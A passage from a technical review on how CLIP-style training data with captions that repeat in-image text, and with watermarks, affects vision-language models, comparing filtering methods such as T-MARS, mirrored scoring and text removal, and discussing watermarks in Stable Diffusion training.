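A parrot caption could hurt training in two ways. The model may match the caption to the lettering and ignore the rest of the picture. The caption may also contain nothing else to learn. If a picture of a mug is captioned only with the mug's slogan, the model never sees the word "mug" with that picture, whether or not it can read the slogan. Training on the same pairs with the words painted out of the images would help separate these explanations, but Lin and colleagues did not do this. Captions with a high overlap rate also tend to be shorter,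 and they suggest this is why raising the rate further did not make the models better at matching written words.

The small scale of these experiments is another reason for caution. Park, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Text Readability in Vision Language Models*, tracked CLIP models as they trained on DataComp-1B, which has 1.4 billion image-text pairs. Object recognition improved from the start, but the ability to match a picture of a written sentence with the same sentence as text appeared abruptly after about 200 million training examples. At about the same point, the models began to score a picture of the sentence higher than a photograph of the scene it described.

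Across these models and 114 public ones, the ability to read text in images appeared at around 40% accuracy on ImageNet. Almost all of Lin and colleagues' models scored below that, but their text-heavy subsets did teach small models to match single written words, an easier test than matching whole sentences. A model trained on billions of image-text pairs has time to learn both objects and letters, so it may not show the large losses seen at 3 million pairs.

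### Higher CLIP scores, worse models

Lin and colleagues sorted image-caption pairs into groups by how far the CLIP score fell when they painted out the text in the image. They then trained models on 3 million pairs from each group, which is the most important experiment for anyone who filters by CLIP score.

| Fall in score without text | Mean CLIP score | ImageNet, ViT-B | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
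|---|---|---|---|
| Score rises instead | 0.319 | 12.3% | 18.1% |
| 0 or more | 0.339 | 7.9% | 12.6% |
| At least 0.1 | 0.351 | 3.1% | 4.1% |
| At least 0.2 | 0.360 | 1.2% | 1.7% |
| At least 0.3 | 0.376 | 0.6% | 0.9% |

Across these five subsets, the higher the mean CLIP score, the less accurate the trained model was. The pattern held when the researchers painted out only the words shared with the caption. The mean score then rose from 0.326 to 0.380 across the subsets, while the ViT-B model's accuracy fell from 7.9% to 0.4%.

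This does not mean that filtering by CLIP score generally makes models worse. Lin and colleagues chose the subsets by how much they depended on text, but a pair can also score high because its caption describes the picture well. All the pairs had also already passed LAION's filter. In unfiltered web data, removing mismatched captions can help a model more than the extra parrot captions harm it.

Results at a much larger scale support this. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's ViT-L/14 to select 5 billion English pairs from 100 billion. They compared this selection with two others of the same size, an unfiltered English sample and a set chosen by a different filter. The model trained on the CLIP selection did best on standard tests such as ImageNet, but it did worse than the model trained on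 the unfiltered sample on tests of cultural diversity, which use images from many parts of the world. The study did not measure in-image text, so it can't show whether the CLIP selection would have been even better without parrot captions.

### The feedback loop

A CLIP model that has learned to read text in images gives high scores to images whose text repeats their captions. When someone uses the model to filter training data, more of these images enter the training set, and the next model can learn to read from them. Using that model as a filter can repeat the cycle.

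The main example is OpenCLIP, a family of openly available CLIP models, many of which were trained on LAION-2B, a dataset filtered using OpenAI's CLIP. Lin and colleagues compared an OpenCLIP model with OpenAI's model, both with ViT-B/32 image encoders, by scoring pictures of single words against the same words as text. The OpenCLIP model averaged 0.368 and OpenAI's model averaged 0.317.

The comparison does not isolate the filter's effect. OpenCLIP trained on about five times as many pairs, from a different collection. The test words came from LAION's captions, which may have favored the model that had trained on them. The two models' scores are also not on a common scale.

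Training on more data could explain the 0.051 gap between OpenCLIP and OpenAI's CLIP without any filter. In the same test, going from 128 million to 1.28 billion unfiltered DataComp pairs raised the average from 0.268 to 0.338, an increase of 0.070, which is larger than that gap.

SCAM's sticky-note photographs provide better evidence. On these, selection by CLIP score lowered the accuracy of the CommonPool ViT-B/16 from 88.7% to 71.2%. Westerhoff and colleagues also tested models of the same design trained on other selections from that pool. Accuracy was 79.2% with a selection modeled on LAION's filter, 91.8% with a filter for captions related to ImageNet's categories, and 91.0% with a filter for images related to those categories. The harm seems to come from selecting by CLIP score, since discarding data does not in itself make a model easier to mislead.

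Another possible explanation is that filtering usually produces a more capable model for the same amount of training, and Park and colleagues found that more capable models are more likely to read text in images. The results for the ImageNet-based filters are some evidence against this. Those filters should also have improved object recognition, but the models trained on their data were slightly harder to mislead than the model trained on unfiltered data.

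There is no good evidence that the problem grows with each round of filtering and training. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 scored only 40.1% on the sticky notes. The same design scored 62.5% when trained on LAION-2B, which was filtered using models from the same family as OpenAI's, so the model trained on the filtered data was less easily misled. Without access to OpenAI's training data, it is hard to say why its models do so badly.

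*Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* comes closest to a test over several rounds. One of its experiments trained four CLIP models in turn, each on the 30% of pairs that the previous model had scored highest. Average performance on 38 tasks rose from 13.5% to 15.6%. The paper did not test for in-image text, and even with longer training, its models of this size labeled only about 10% of ImageNet photographs correctly. That is far below the accuracy at which Park and colleagues saw models begin to read text, so a text-driven loop may not have been able to start.

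The same experiments suggest mixing unfiltered pairs back into the filtered data as a precaution. ImageNet accuracy was 7.3% when the researchers trained for longer on only the pairs that OpenAI's CLIP preferred, 9.0% when they trained on all the data, and 9.8% when they trained on a mixture of the two. Mixing should also dilute the parrot captions, though nobody has measured by how much. Running several rounds with larger models and testing each model on SCAM would show whether the loop gets stronger.

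### Models that need to read

Parrot captions are useful for training models that need to read text in images. Lin and colleagues tested this with BLIP, a vision-language model that can write captions and answer questions about images. They pre-trained it on different sets of 3 million image-caption pairs and then fine-tuned it for each task.

TextVQA and TextCaps require the model to read words in photographs, while VQAv2 and COCO mostly test whether it recognizes what a picture shows. The question-answering columns give accuracy in percent, and the caption columns give CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption matches captions written by people.

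| Pre-training images | TextVQA | TextCaps captions | VQAv2 | COCO captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without text | 13.7 | 41.5 | 71.2 | 116.2 |
| With text, no overlap with caption | 14.0 | 44.6 | 71.1 | 116.3 |
| Random sample | 15.4 | 53.7 | 71.1 | 115.6 |
| Text adds 0 or more to the score | 18.8 | 84.5 | 70.0 | 111.9 |
| Only with text | 19.1 | 92.1 | 68.9 | 108.9 |
| Text adds at least 0.3 to the score | 18.4 | 91.1 | 64.2 | 95.3 |

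Pre-training only on images with text, rather than on text-free images, more than doubled the TextCaps score and lowered the COCO score by about 6%. The COCO drop is much smaller than CLIP's drop on ImageNet, probably because fine-tuning on ordinary photographs restored some of what pre-training had missed.

The second row suggests that the model learns to read from pairs whose captions repeat the text in the image. The images in that row all contain text, but their captions don't repeat it, and the model trained on them read hardly any better than one trained on images without text. The pairs that teach reading are also the ones that did the most damage to CLIP's object recognition.

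The trade-off is uneven, however. The fourth row gains most of the reading ability with a modest loss elsewhere. In the last row, where the score depends most heavily on text, performance falls sharply on ordinary photographs and reading also gets slightly worse. Even the best models answered only about a fifth of the TextVQA questions correctly, so the results are better evidence of the trade-off's direction than of its size in a modern chatbot.

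### Reading at larger scale

Larger experiments suggest that training on text-heavy images need not reduce a model's visual ability much. In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained 2-billion-parameter image encoders on images alone, using the DINOv2 method. They then connected each encoder to a language model and tested it on 16 sets of questions about images.

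With the full collection of 2 billion images, the system scored 26.8% on questions about text and charts. Training on only the half of the images that contained text raised this to 33.2%. Training on only charts, tables and documents, 1.3% of the collection, raised it to 40.4%, above the 36.1% of a CLIP encoder of the same size trained on the full collection with captions. Training used 2 billion images for every encoder, counting repeats, so each image in the smallest set was used nearly 80 times. Scores on questions that depend mainly on visual detail fell by less than one point with either filtered set, and scores on general questions fell by about two points with the smallest set.

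These encoders were trained without captions, so they couldn't use the lettering as a shortcut for matching images to captions. The result fits the evidence from CLIP that text in images does little harm unless the captions repeat it. The tests differ, though, and the gains were much larger for charts than for words in photographs, where the score rose by only 3.6 points even with the smallest set.

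Captions can still help a model learn to read text in images. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, trained a CLIP encoder and a DINO encoder on the same 10 million images. Simple classifiers on their features did about equally well on ImageNet. When each encoder was used in a chatbot, CLIP scored 47.5% on two tests that require reading, compared with 40.0% for DINO, and the two were nearly level on general questions, reasoning and documents. At this scale, learning to read from captions did not clearly hurt performance in those areas.

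A drop in ImageNet accuracy may also overstate the harm to a chatbot. In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026), more pre-training of the image encoder raised ImageNet accuracy but did not improve average performance on questions about images.

Reading text and seeing the rest of an image can also interfere with each other after training. *Where Vision Becomes Text* (2026) compared how five vision-language models process images with and without their text, to find the internal signal that carries the words. Removing that signal improved counting by up to 6.9 percentage points in one model, Qwen3-VL-4B. But when Hufe and colleagues suppressed reading in CLIP, their method lowered word recognition by 8 to 30 points.

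Developers of vision-language models increasingly choose how much data to include for teaching reading. *MiniCPM-V 4.5* (2025) describes a model still trained on LAION-2B, but its developers used CLIP to remove irrelevant pairs and also generated images of text to teach reading. *DeepSeek-OCR* (2025) describes a model built mainly to read documents and trained on 70% text-recognition data, 20% general images and 10% plain text. Such data makes parrot captions less necessary for teaching reading, so developers who include it could probably remove many of those captions from their web data without losing much reading ability. Neither paper tested this directly.

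## Masking, removing or flipping in-image text before filtering

A dataset builder who wants fewer parrot captions can drop every image that contains text, but that also drops useful pictures, such as the wine bottle with "vintage" on its label. More selective methods try to estimate whether an image would still match its caption if CLIP couldn't read the words.

### How T-MARS scores a picture without its text

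Maini and colleagues proposed such a method in 2023 and named it T-MARS, short for Text Masking and Re-Scoring. It has four steps:

1. The FAST text detector draws a box around each piece of text in the image. It finds the text but doesn't read it.
2. The program fills each box with the average color of the surrounding pixels.
3. A pre-trained CLIP model scores the masked image against the original caption.
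4. The program keeps the half of the pairs with the highest scores.

For an image $I$ with caption $T$, image encoder $f$, text encoder $g$ and masking function $m$, the filter keeps the pair when

$$\cos\big(f(m(I)),\,g(T)\big)\;\ge\;\alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the median score. The new model then trains on the original images. The mask only affects which pairs get in, so the training data contains no painted patches, and the wine bottle keeps its label.

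On DataComp's raw web data, Maini and colleagues used a fixed CLIP-score cutoff of 0.281 instead of the median. With ViT-B/32, about 30% of the image-caption pairs reach that score unmasked, but only about 20% did after masking. If they used the same CLIP model, roughly a third of the pairs that pass an ordinary filter would fail once their text was masked. Some of those would fail only because the mask covered part of the object.

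### What the filter kept and lost

Maini and colleagues ran the filter on the 500 LAION pairs they had sorted by hand. For comparison, the last column of the table shows an older rule, which Radenovic and colleagues proposed in 2023. The rule drops a pair if five consecutive characters recognized in the image also appear in the caption.

| What matches the caption | Share of sample | Pairs | Kept by T-MARS | Kept by text matching |
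|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture, with no text in the image | 46.7% | 234 | 67% | 99% |
| Picture, with unrelated text | 9.8% | 49 | 71% | 89% |
| Picture and text | 19.1% | 96 | 48% | 22% |
| Text only | 20.7% | 103 | 7% | 8% |
| Nothing | 3.7% | 18 | 29% | 100% |

T-MARS dropped 95 of the 103 text-only pairs, as intended, but it also dropped 76 of the 234 purely visual pairs. Those images had no text to mask, so it dropped them only because CLIP gave them low scores. Some may have had poor captions, but Maini and colleagues also note that CLIP scores are noisy and not well calibrated across images.

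The filter kept 46 of the 96 images in which both the picture and the text matched the caption. For example, one picture of Superman contains the words "I can read: Superman", which its caption repeats. With the words masked, the picture matches only part of the caption, so the score falls even though the picture is good. The mask may also hide part of the subject.

T-MARS filtering raised the share of pairs whose picture matches the caption from 76% to about 95%. The share whose in-image text matches the caption fell from 40% to about 22%, which would still leave a model plenty of pairs to learn reading from. Maini and colleagues did not test whether T-MARS makes models harder to mislead with written words.

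### Accuracy on LAION and DataComp

The first comparison used a sample of 64 million LAION pairs. Each model trained on 64 million examples, so if a filter kept half the data, the model went through each remaining pair twice.

| Filter | Pairs kept | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 26.3% | 20.4% |
| Ordinary CLIP score | 50% | 25.7% | 20.1% |
| Text matching | 86.4% | 29.1% | 23.1% |
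| T-MARS | 50% | 32.5% | 25.8% |

The second and fourth rows keep the same share of the data and differ mainly in the mask, which added 6.8 points for the ResNet-50. T-MARS's advantage over unfiltered data grew with scale, from 0.9 points on a sample of 2 million pairs to 6.1 points on 64 million.

The next table shows results for a ViT-B/32 trained on DataComp's medium pool of 128 million raw pairs. The retrieval figures in the first two rows come from *DataComp*.

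| Filter | Pairs kept | ImageNet | Retrieval | Average of 38 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 128 million | 17.6% | 21.9% | 25.8% |
| CLIP score, top 30% | 38 million | 27.3% | 25.1% | 32.8% |
| Text matching | 34 million | 29.4% | 26.0% | 34.3% |
| T-MARS | 25 million | 33.0% | 29.4% | 36.1% |

Maini and colleagues print different retrieval figures for the first two rows, 25.8% and 32.8%. These are the 38-task averages, repeated in the wrong column. The misprint makes T-MARS appear 3.4 points worse at retrieval than CLIP-score filtering, when it is 4.3 points better.

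*DataComp* tried a range of cutoffs and found that keeping about 30% of pairs worked best for the plain CLIP score, so T-MARS was compared with that method at its best setting. T-MARS leads by 5.7 points on ImageNet. The T-MARS paper's headline figure of 6.5 points comes from combining T-MARS with a second filter, C-SSFT, which fine-tunes a CLIP model on cleaner captions and drops the pairs that score lowest during fine-tuning. The combination reached 33.8%.

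### Why a stricter CLIP score hurts on LAION and helps on raw data

CLIP-score filtering raised ImageNet accuracy by almost 10 points on DataComp's pool, but filtering LAION by CLIP score a second time slightly lowered accuracy. One reason is that LAION's builders had already removed about as many pairs as is useful. Their cutoff of 0.28 keeps roughly the top 30% of DataComp's raw pairs by score, which is about the share that worked best there. Keeping the better half of LAION is therefore roughly like keeping the top 15% of DataComp's pool, which is much stricter than the best cutoff. LAION's builders also required English captions. When *DataComp* applied both the score cutoff and the English requirement to its medium pool, only 13 million pairs remained, about 10%. A model trained on them reached 23.0% on ImageNet, compared with 27.3% for the top 30% by score, though the two filters used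 different CLIP models.

The other reason is that the first cut had already removed most mismatched captions. They made up only 3.7% of the hand-sorted LAION sample, while text-only pairs, which tend to score high, were more than five times as common. Masking the text lowers the scores of these pairs, so a second cut on LAION can then help.

### How much each kind of pair helps or harms

Maini and colleagues also tested the five kinds of pairs in a small controlled experiment. They started with 180,000 captioned ImageNet photographs, added varying numbers of pairs of one kind, and trained a CLIP-type model for 600 steps. They then measured its accuracy on Imagenette, a ten-category subset of ImageNet. They defined the utility of each kind of pair as

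$$U=\frac{\Delta\,\text{accuracy}}{\Delta\,\text{samples (in millions)}}$$

| Added pairs | Utility |
|---|---|
| Picture and text match | +0.27 |
| Picture matches, text is random | +0.24 |
| Picture matches, no text | +0.23 |
| Nothing matches | −0.80 |
| Only the text matches | −0.89 |

If accuracy is on a scale from 0 to 1, as the size of these figures suggests, 10,000 text-only pairs lowered it by about 0.9 percentage points. Pairs whose picture matched the caption were about equally useful regardless of the text in the picture. This is the main argument against removing every image with text, and it fits Lin and colleagues' finding that text does little harm when the caption doesn't repeat it.

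The figure for text-only pairs probably overstates the harm of a real book cover. Maini and colleagues made these pairs by writing a photograph's title on a random image from another data set, so the right words appeared on an unrelated picture. The near-equal harm shows that adding the right words does little to reduce the harm of a mismatched picture, but it is weaker evidence about a cover with a plain background or a relevant illustration.

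Maini and colleagues conclude that removing a bad pair helps about three times as much as adding a good one. That ratio depends on their set-up. They fixed the number of training steps, so each bad pair also took training time away from a good one. They also measured the effect of adding good pairs from a different starting point, a dataset that already contained 90,000 text-only pairs, because the model otherwise learned to ignore the text.

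### Matching the words costs more and loses more

Text matching has to find the words and recognize them, which Maini and colleagues estimate takes ten times as much computation as masking. Recognition also fails on many web images, such as those with stylized lettering, and the filter then misses parrot captions. T-MARS avoids this problem because it only needs to locate the text to mask it.

When recognition works, the rule is too crude. It kept only 21 of the 96 images in which both picture and text matched, fewer than half as many as T-MARS. It also kept every mismatched pair, so it can't replace a CLIP-score filter on raw web data.

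The rule kept about 65% of the hand-sorted sample but 86.4% of the LAION pairs in the training runs. Despite this unexplained difference, Maini and colleagues describe the proportions as approximately the same. The rule evidently caught much less text in the training runs than in the pilot, so a better text recognizer might have narrowed T-MARS's lead.

### Mirroring the image

Yu and colleagues hide text from CLIP without a text detector by computing the usual CLIP score on a mirror image, which they call the flipped-CLIP score. CLIP can still recognize a mirrored dog, but it has trouble reading mirrored text because OpenAI never flipped images during training. One web image captioned "BLUES: Summer Licks by Various Artists" scored 0.402 normally and 0.152 when mirrored. Another, captioned as the deck plan of a cruise ship, fell from 0.401 to 0.079.

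Flipping only adds the work of embedding the mirrored images, since the embeddings supplied with DataComp are for the originals. T-MARS also needs new embeddings, as well as text detection. Flipping would probably fail with a scoring model that had trained on mirrored images, and it can't hide a word such as "MOM" that reads the same both ways.

Yu and colleagues compared the two scores by keeping the top 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of the pairs. The flipped score gave better results when they kept 40% or less, especially at 10% and 20%. They trained one model per setting, so small differences may be noise. Their final pipeline combined a loose cutoff of 0.19 for the flipped score with a matching score from BLIP. This left 54 million pairs, and the resulting model averaged 32.2% over the 38 tasks.

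Further steps raised the average to 36.2%, almost the same as T-MARS's 36.1%. But those steps included choosing images that resembled the training sets of 22 of the test tasks, so the final figure is weak evidence of how well mirroring works on its own.

Yu and colleagues also tried masking text before scoring and report that it did not work well for them, but they give no figures. This is hard to reconcile with T-MARS's large gains, and neither paper reports masked and mirrored scores on the same pairs. Yu and colleagues also found that filters developed on the medium pool gave inconsistent results on the large one. Maini and colleagues tested T-MARS only up to the medium pool.

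Another variation edits the caption instead of the image. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Devil in the Number*, deleted numbers and anything in brackets before scoring, reasoning that a stray product code can lower the score of a good pair. On DataComp's smallest pool, ImageNet accuracy was 4.8%, compared with 5.0% for the baseline, when they kept the top 30% of pairs, and 4.6%, compared with 4.5%, when they kept the top 40%. These differences are too small to establish that the method works, and the baseline also used a different CLIP model for scoring. Deleting numbers also leaves most parrot captions unchanged.

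### Removing or blurring all images with text

Cao and colleagues ran a text detector on Apple's 1.1 billion training pairs, dropped the roughly 40% with detected text in their images, and trained a CLIP model on the other 0.7 billion. They trained another model on all the images with the text blurred. Each model trained for 340,000 steps with batches of about 32,000 pairs, so the smaller data set was repeated more often, but the amount of training was the same.

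ImageNet-Atr is a test set for typographic attacks. Each ImageNet test image has the name of a wrong category written on it at a random position. For each of the 1,000 categories, the wrong name is the category that OpenAI's ViT-B/16 most often confused it with, so the picture may already look like what the label names. The table shows results for ViT-B/16 models.

| Training data | ImageNet | ImageNet-Atr |
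|---|---|---|
| Random 0.7 billion pairs | 68.2% | 35.7% |
| All 1.1 billion pairs | 68.7% | 35.7% |
| All pairs, text blurred | 68.3% | 45.8% |
| 0.7 billion pairs without text | 70.8% | 68.8% |

When a wrong label appeared in the picture, the model trained without images containing text lost 2 points, while the model trained on everything lost 33. The model trained without these images was also slightly better on clean photographs and at matching photographs with captions. With the larger ViT-L/14, the gain on ImageNet shrank to 0.3 points (76.3% against 76.0%), but accuracy on ImageNet-Atr still rose from 41.5% to 74.6%. For a large model, the main reason to remove images containing text is that written words then mislead it less.

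Lin and colleagues' experiments left open whether parrot captions do harm by teaching a model to read or by containing nothing else to learn. Blurring the text removes most of the opportunity to learn to read, but it left ImageNet accuracy about the same, while dropping the pairs raised it by two points. This suggests that the captions' lack of other content harms object recognition more than learning to read does. The evidence is imperfect because blurring also damages the picture. The detector may also have missed some words in images that contained several, which would explain why the model still followed the written label so often.

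Removing the images also discards informative text. Cao and colleagues accept this loss and recommend a separate text-recognition system for anyone who needs to read text in images. Yu and colleagues are more cautious because many tasks depend on text in scenes.

Lin and colleagues filtered LAION-2B to build a public data set of images without text. They removed every image in which their software found text, kept pairs with a CLIP score above 0.3 and an aesthetics score above 0.45, and then removed near-duplicates. This left 107 million pairs. A CLIP model trained on them reached 52.6% on ImageNet and an average of 44.3% over 38 tasks. When comparing a picture of a single word with the same word as text, the model gave an average score of 0.163, about half the 0.317 that OpenAI's model gave.

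OpenAI's model does much better on ImageNet, at 63.3%, and the OpenCLIP model trained on LAION-2B reaches 66.6%. The gap doesn't isolate the effect of removing text, because both models also trained on far more than 107 million pairs. OpenAI used almost four times as many and OpenCLIP about twenty times as many. About 900 million LAION-2B images contained no detected text, but later filtering steps discarded nearly nine in ten of them. A fairer test would compare the 107 million pairs with an equally large set that had gone through the same steps except the text filter.

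### Compared with the filters of 2025 and 2026

T-MARS was among the top entries on DataComp's medium leaderboard in 2023, but learned filters have since outperformed it. The best known is the data filtering network, or DFN, a CLIP model trained to score training data. Shechter and Carmon retested several of these filters on the 119 million pairs from the medium pool that they could still download.

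| Filter | ImageNet | Average of 38 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| T-MARS, as Maini and colleagues report it | 33.0% | 36.1% |
| DFN | 36.7% | 36.4% |
| DFN combined with two other filters | 38.1% | 37.8% |
| Shechter and Carmon's mixture of 12 scores | 35.9% | 37.1% |
| The same mixture, repeating the best pairs | 40.1% | 37.5% |

T-MARS trails the best of these by 7 points on ImageNet but by less than 2 in average score. More than half of the ImageNet gap comes from repetition, because Shechter and Carmon's sampling method showed the model some pairs up to 56 times, whereas T-MARS repeats all the pairs it keeps about equally. The original DFN also relied on private data. A version that Shechter and Carmon built from public data scored 34.2% on ImageNet and 34.8% on average, so T-MARS remains competitive for a team without private data.

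Dead links make these comparisons less precise than they appear. According to *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025), 22.3% of the medium pool's image addresses no longer worked by June 2024. Shechter and Carmon estimate that missing images lowered their results by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point.

High accuracy also doesn't show that a filter has removed parrot captions. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) ranks DFN-5B, a collection selected by a learned filter, among the best training sets in its comparison by average model performance, but that ranking doesn't measure how often the captions repeat words in the images. A learned filter may penalize such pairs if they don't help with the tasks it learned from, but it doesn't hide the text and check whether the caption still matches the image.

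Newer methods are hard to compare directly with T-MARS. *What Does the Caption Really Say?* (2026), which selects image-text pairs by swapping phrases in their captions, treats comparisons with T-MARS, DFN and Sieve as a supplement to its main test because those systems also differ in factors such as source data and compute. Other work still uses the plain CLIP score as the main baseline. In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026), Kang, Li and colleagues had the coding agent Claude Code design filters for DataComp's smallest pool. Its filter clearly beat keeping the top 30% of pairs by CLIP score, which they call the strongest baseline. T-MARS had already beaten that baseline on the same pool, but only narrowly, with an average score of 17.9% against 17.3%.

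Recaptioning changes the caption instead of discarding the pair. *HQ-CLIP* (2025) describes it as a second strategy alongside filtering. *TuringViT* (2026) first removes poor images, then generates several captions for each remaining image, checks them, and ranks them by accuracy of fit to the image and informativeness. A mug whose web caption gave only its slogan could then get a caption that includes the word "mug", which filtering cannot add. In 2023, T-MARS matched a set of machine-written captions on DataComp's average and beat it by more than two points on ImageNet, but captioning models have improved a lot since.

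A new caption can still repeat in-image text if the captioning model copies it. *Re-LAION-Caption 19M* wrote new captions for its images but still filtered them by in-image text. It dropped images with scribbles or tiny print, about 3.3 million of 39.1 million, and kept those with almost no text or with large, clear lettering. Only about 4,000 of the kept images had large, clear lettering, and it included them because clear text is useful for training image generators.

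## Watermarks, logos and stock-photo text in training data and image generators

When a stock agency prints its name across a photo of a beach, the caption usually describes only the beach. The caption shares no words with the text in the image, so its overlap rate is zero and a filter against parrot captions keeps the pair. T-MARS masks the name before scoring the pair, but a model trained on the filtered data still learns from the unmasked photo. CLIP's training does little to reward learning a mark that captions don't mention, but an image generator may learn to draw it.

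### How stock photos get through the filter

The best-documented marks belong to Getty Images, which licenses photographs. It sued Stability AI, the British company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, and the High Court of Justice's judgment, *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), describes how Getty's websites work. Each picture has its own web address and a caption in the alt text, and LAION's builders collected both. A translucent gray banner with the name Getty Images, or iStock on the company's sister site, covers part of every picture until a customer buys a license.

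Such pairs can score well despite the banner. As before, let $v$ be a pair's CLIP score without the text and $d$ the amount the text adds. The pair passes LAION's filter when $v + d \ge 0.28$. A sharp photo with an accurate caption might have a $v$ of 0.31. If the banner lowers the score by 0.01, the pair still passes at 0.30. An unwatermarked snapshot captioned with its file name fails. The filter can therefore raise the share of watermarked photos even though the watermark doesn't raise their scores. This would help explain why stock-photo sites had the highest pass rate of any category in Hong and colleagues' audit of CommonPool.

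If the caption also names the agency, $d$ can be positive, and the pair may pass because the name appears in both the image and the caption. The same often happens with brand logos, since the caption of a shoe advertisement is likely to name the brand. The brand match is informative because the brand is a fact about the shoe, while an agency's name only identifies who sells the photo.

Captions also affect what a generator learns about the banner. If they regularly name the agency, the model can connect the banner with that name and leave the banner out when the prompt doesn't mention the agency. Otherwise, the model will probably associate the banner with whatever else the captions have in common, such as a subject or style.

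Excluding Getty's own web addresses from the training data would not remove all its watermarks. In an internal chat disclosed in the court case, Stability's staff blamed one Getty watermark on people who copy Getty's pictures to Pinterest. Finding those copies requires looking at the images.

### LAION's watermark classifier

LAION's *watermark-detection* (2021) is a public repository with data and software for training a classifier that estimates the probability that an image has a watermark. A second repository, which LAION (2022) opened the following March, holds the first version of the model for LAION-5B. LAION-5B includes the classifier's scores, so anyone who makes a subset can choose a cutoff.

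The High Court of Justice heard no evidence that the developers of Stable Diffusion filtered out watermarked images when they first trained the model, for version 1.1. For version 1.2, they continued training on images with an estimated watermark probability below 0.5. The technical experts on both sides thought that later versions had probably been trained with a filter too, although the notes published with those versions did not list one.

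A cutoff of 0.5 can leave many watermarks behind. Suppose the classifier is well calibrated, which means that 30% of the images it scores at 0.3 really have a watermark. If $p_i$ is the score of image $i$, the expected number of watermarked images that pass is

$$\sum_{i:\;p_i<0.5} p_i$$

If a billion images passed the filter with a hypothetical average watermark score of 0.05, about 50 million of them would have a watermark. This assumes that LAION's scores are well calibrated, which they may not be. Thomas Brox, Stability's expert, could not say whether the 0.5 cutoff was cautious or how many watermarked images it had left in the data. He and Hany Farid, Getty's expert, agreed that even the best filter would miss some.

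It is also unclear how many watermarked images the training data must contain before a generator reproduces the watermark. The experts cited a study in which generators memorized whole images that appeared between 200 and 3,000 times in the training data, but they did not know whether the same range applies to watermarks. If it did, a filter would have to be extremely accurate, because one that catches 99% of a million photos with the same banner still leaves 10,000.

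Stability had trouble with watermarks well after version 1.2. In February 2023, a staff member wrote that a model in training still produced clearly visible watermarks, and that this was to be expected because they were "in half of the data". The judge, Joanna Smith, took this to mean that about half the images in that training set had watermarks. A month later, the team was removing watermarked images for its next model, Stable Diffusion XL. One tool, which the staff called the "watermark killer", seemed to make the model put random furniture in its pictures, for reasons not given in the chats.

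### The Chinese watermark and the "carton" class

A watermark that appears mostly with one kind of object can also mislead a model that labels images. The standard example is ImageNet's "carton" class. Many of its training photos have a watermark in Chinese characters, usually in the center, and often a web domain or timestamp in the bottom-right corner. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) describes how VGG16, an older image network trained on ImageNet, uses the characters as evidence for "carton".

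A little probability shows why a rare mark can be such a strong cue. Write $m$ for the presence of the watermark. Then

$$\frac{P(\text{carton}\mid m)}{P(\text{other}\mid m)}=\frac{P(m\mid \text{carton})}{P(m\mid \text{other})}\times\frac{P(\text{carton})}{P(\text{other})}$$

As an invented example, suppose the mark appears in 15% of carton photos and 0.015% of the rest, making it 1,000 times as common in carton photos. With 1,000 equally common classes, the odds that a photo shows a carton are 1 to 999 before seeing the mark and about even after. The mark therefore raises the probability of "carton" from 0.1% to about 50%, although hardly any photos in the data set have it. A stock agency's banner that appears equally often on photos of every subject doesn't help a labeling model tell them apart.

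In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), Li and others showed that models from ResNet-50 to CLIP use the Chinese watermark as a cue for "carton". Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues describe this finding in *SLANT* (2024), their study of misleading logos. OpenAI did not train CLIP on ImageNet's labels, so CLIP must have learned the association from captioned web images, possibly from online product listings, where sellers' watermarks and packaged goods often appear together.

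Qraitem and colleagues found in their later work on web artifacts that text and logos can change a model's label even when they are transparent, so operators can't assume a faint mark is harmless.

Other classes may have similar problems. *Mark My Words* (2023) examines which ImageNet classes respond to watermarks, and raises the possibility that the weakness carries over when someone fine-tunes an ImageNet model for a new task. Many teams start from such models, so a model built for a hospital or a factory could unintentionally respond to watermarks.

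*SwordBench* (2026) later tested CLIP itself, along with SigLIP and DINOv2, by adding text watermarks to photos from ten ImageNet classes. The watermarks lowered accuracy for CLIP and SigLIP but not at all for DINOv2. The paper suggests this is because only models trained with text learn to use written hints, which fits Jenq and Shen's results with titles on product photos.

The main test in *SwordBench* keeps only the pairs of watermark and class that cause a large drop, so its results don't show how large the effect is in ordinary use. Training without captions also doesn't protect a model in general. VGG16 was trained without captions but still learned the carton watermark from class labels. DINOv2 had neither captions nor labels to connect with a mark.

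Watermarks are not always the strongest misleading cue. *MiMu* (2025) reports that models trained on ImageNet-9, a small version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, relied more on backgrounds than on watermarks. The watermarks varied in font, size and position, which probably made them harder to learn than a mark that always looks the same.

Reducing a model's reliance on one misleading cue can increase its reliance on another, a dilemma described by Li and others. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) points out that real data contain several such cues, and any set of edited training images covers only some of them. A team that retrains a labeling model on photos with the watermarks removed should therefore also test it on unfamiliar backgrounds.

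### Why generators draw watermarks

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model. It starts from random noise and removes the noise in steps until a picture that fits the prompt is left. Versions 1.1 to 1.4 use the text encoder from OpenAI's CLIP to represent the prompt, but they learn to draw from training images. In training, the program adds noise to a compressed image and the model tries to predict that noise. In simplified form, the loss is

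$$L=\big\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\,t,\,c)\big\rVert^2$$

where $\epsilon$ is the noise, $z_t$ the noisy image at step $t$, $c$ the embedded caption and $\epsilon_\theta$ the model's prediction. Errors count everywhere in the image, including under the banner. A generator therefore lowers its loss by learning the mark, even if the mark is on every image and would be of no use to CLIP.

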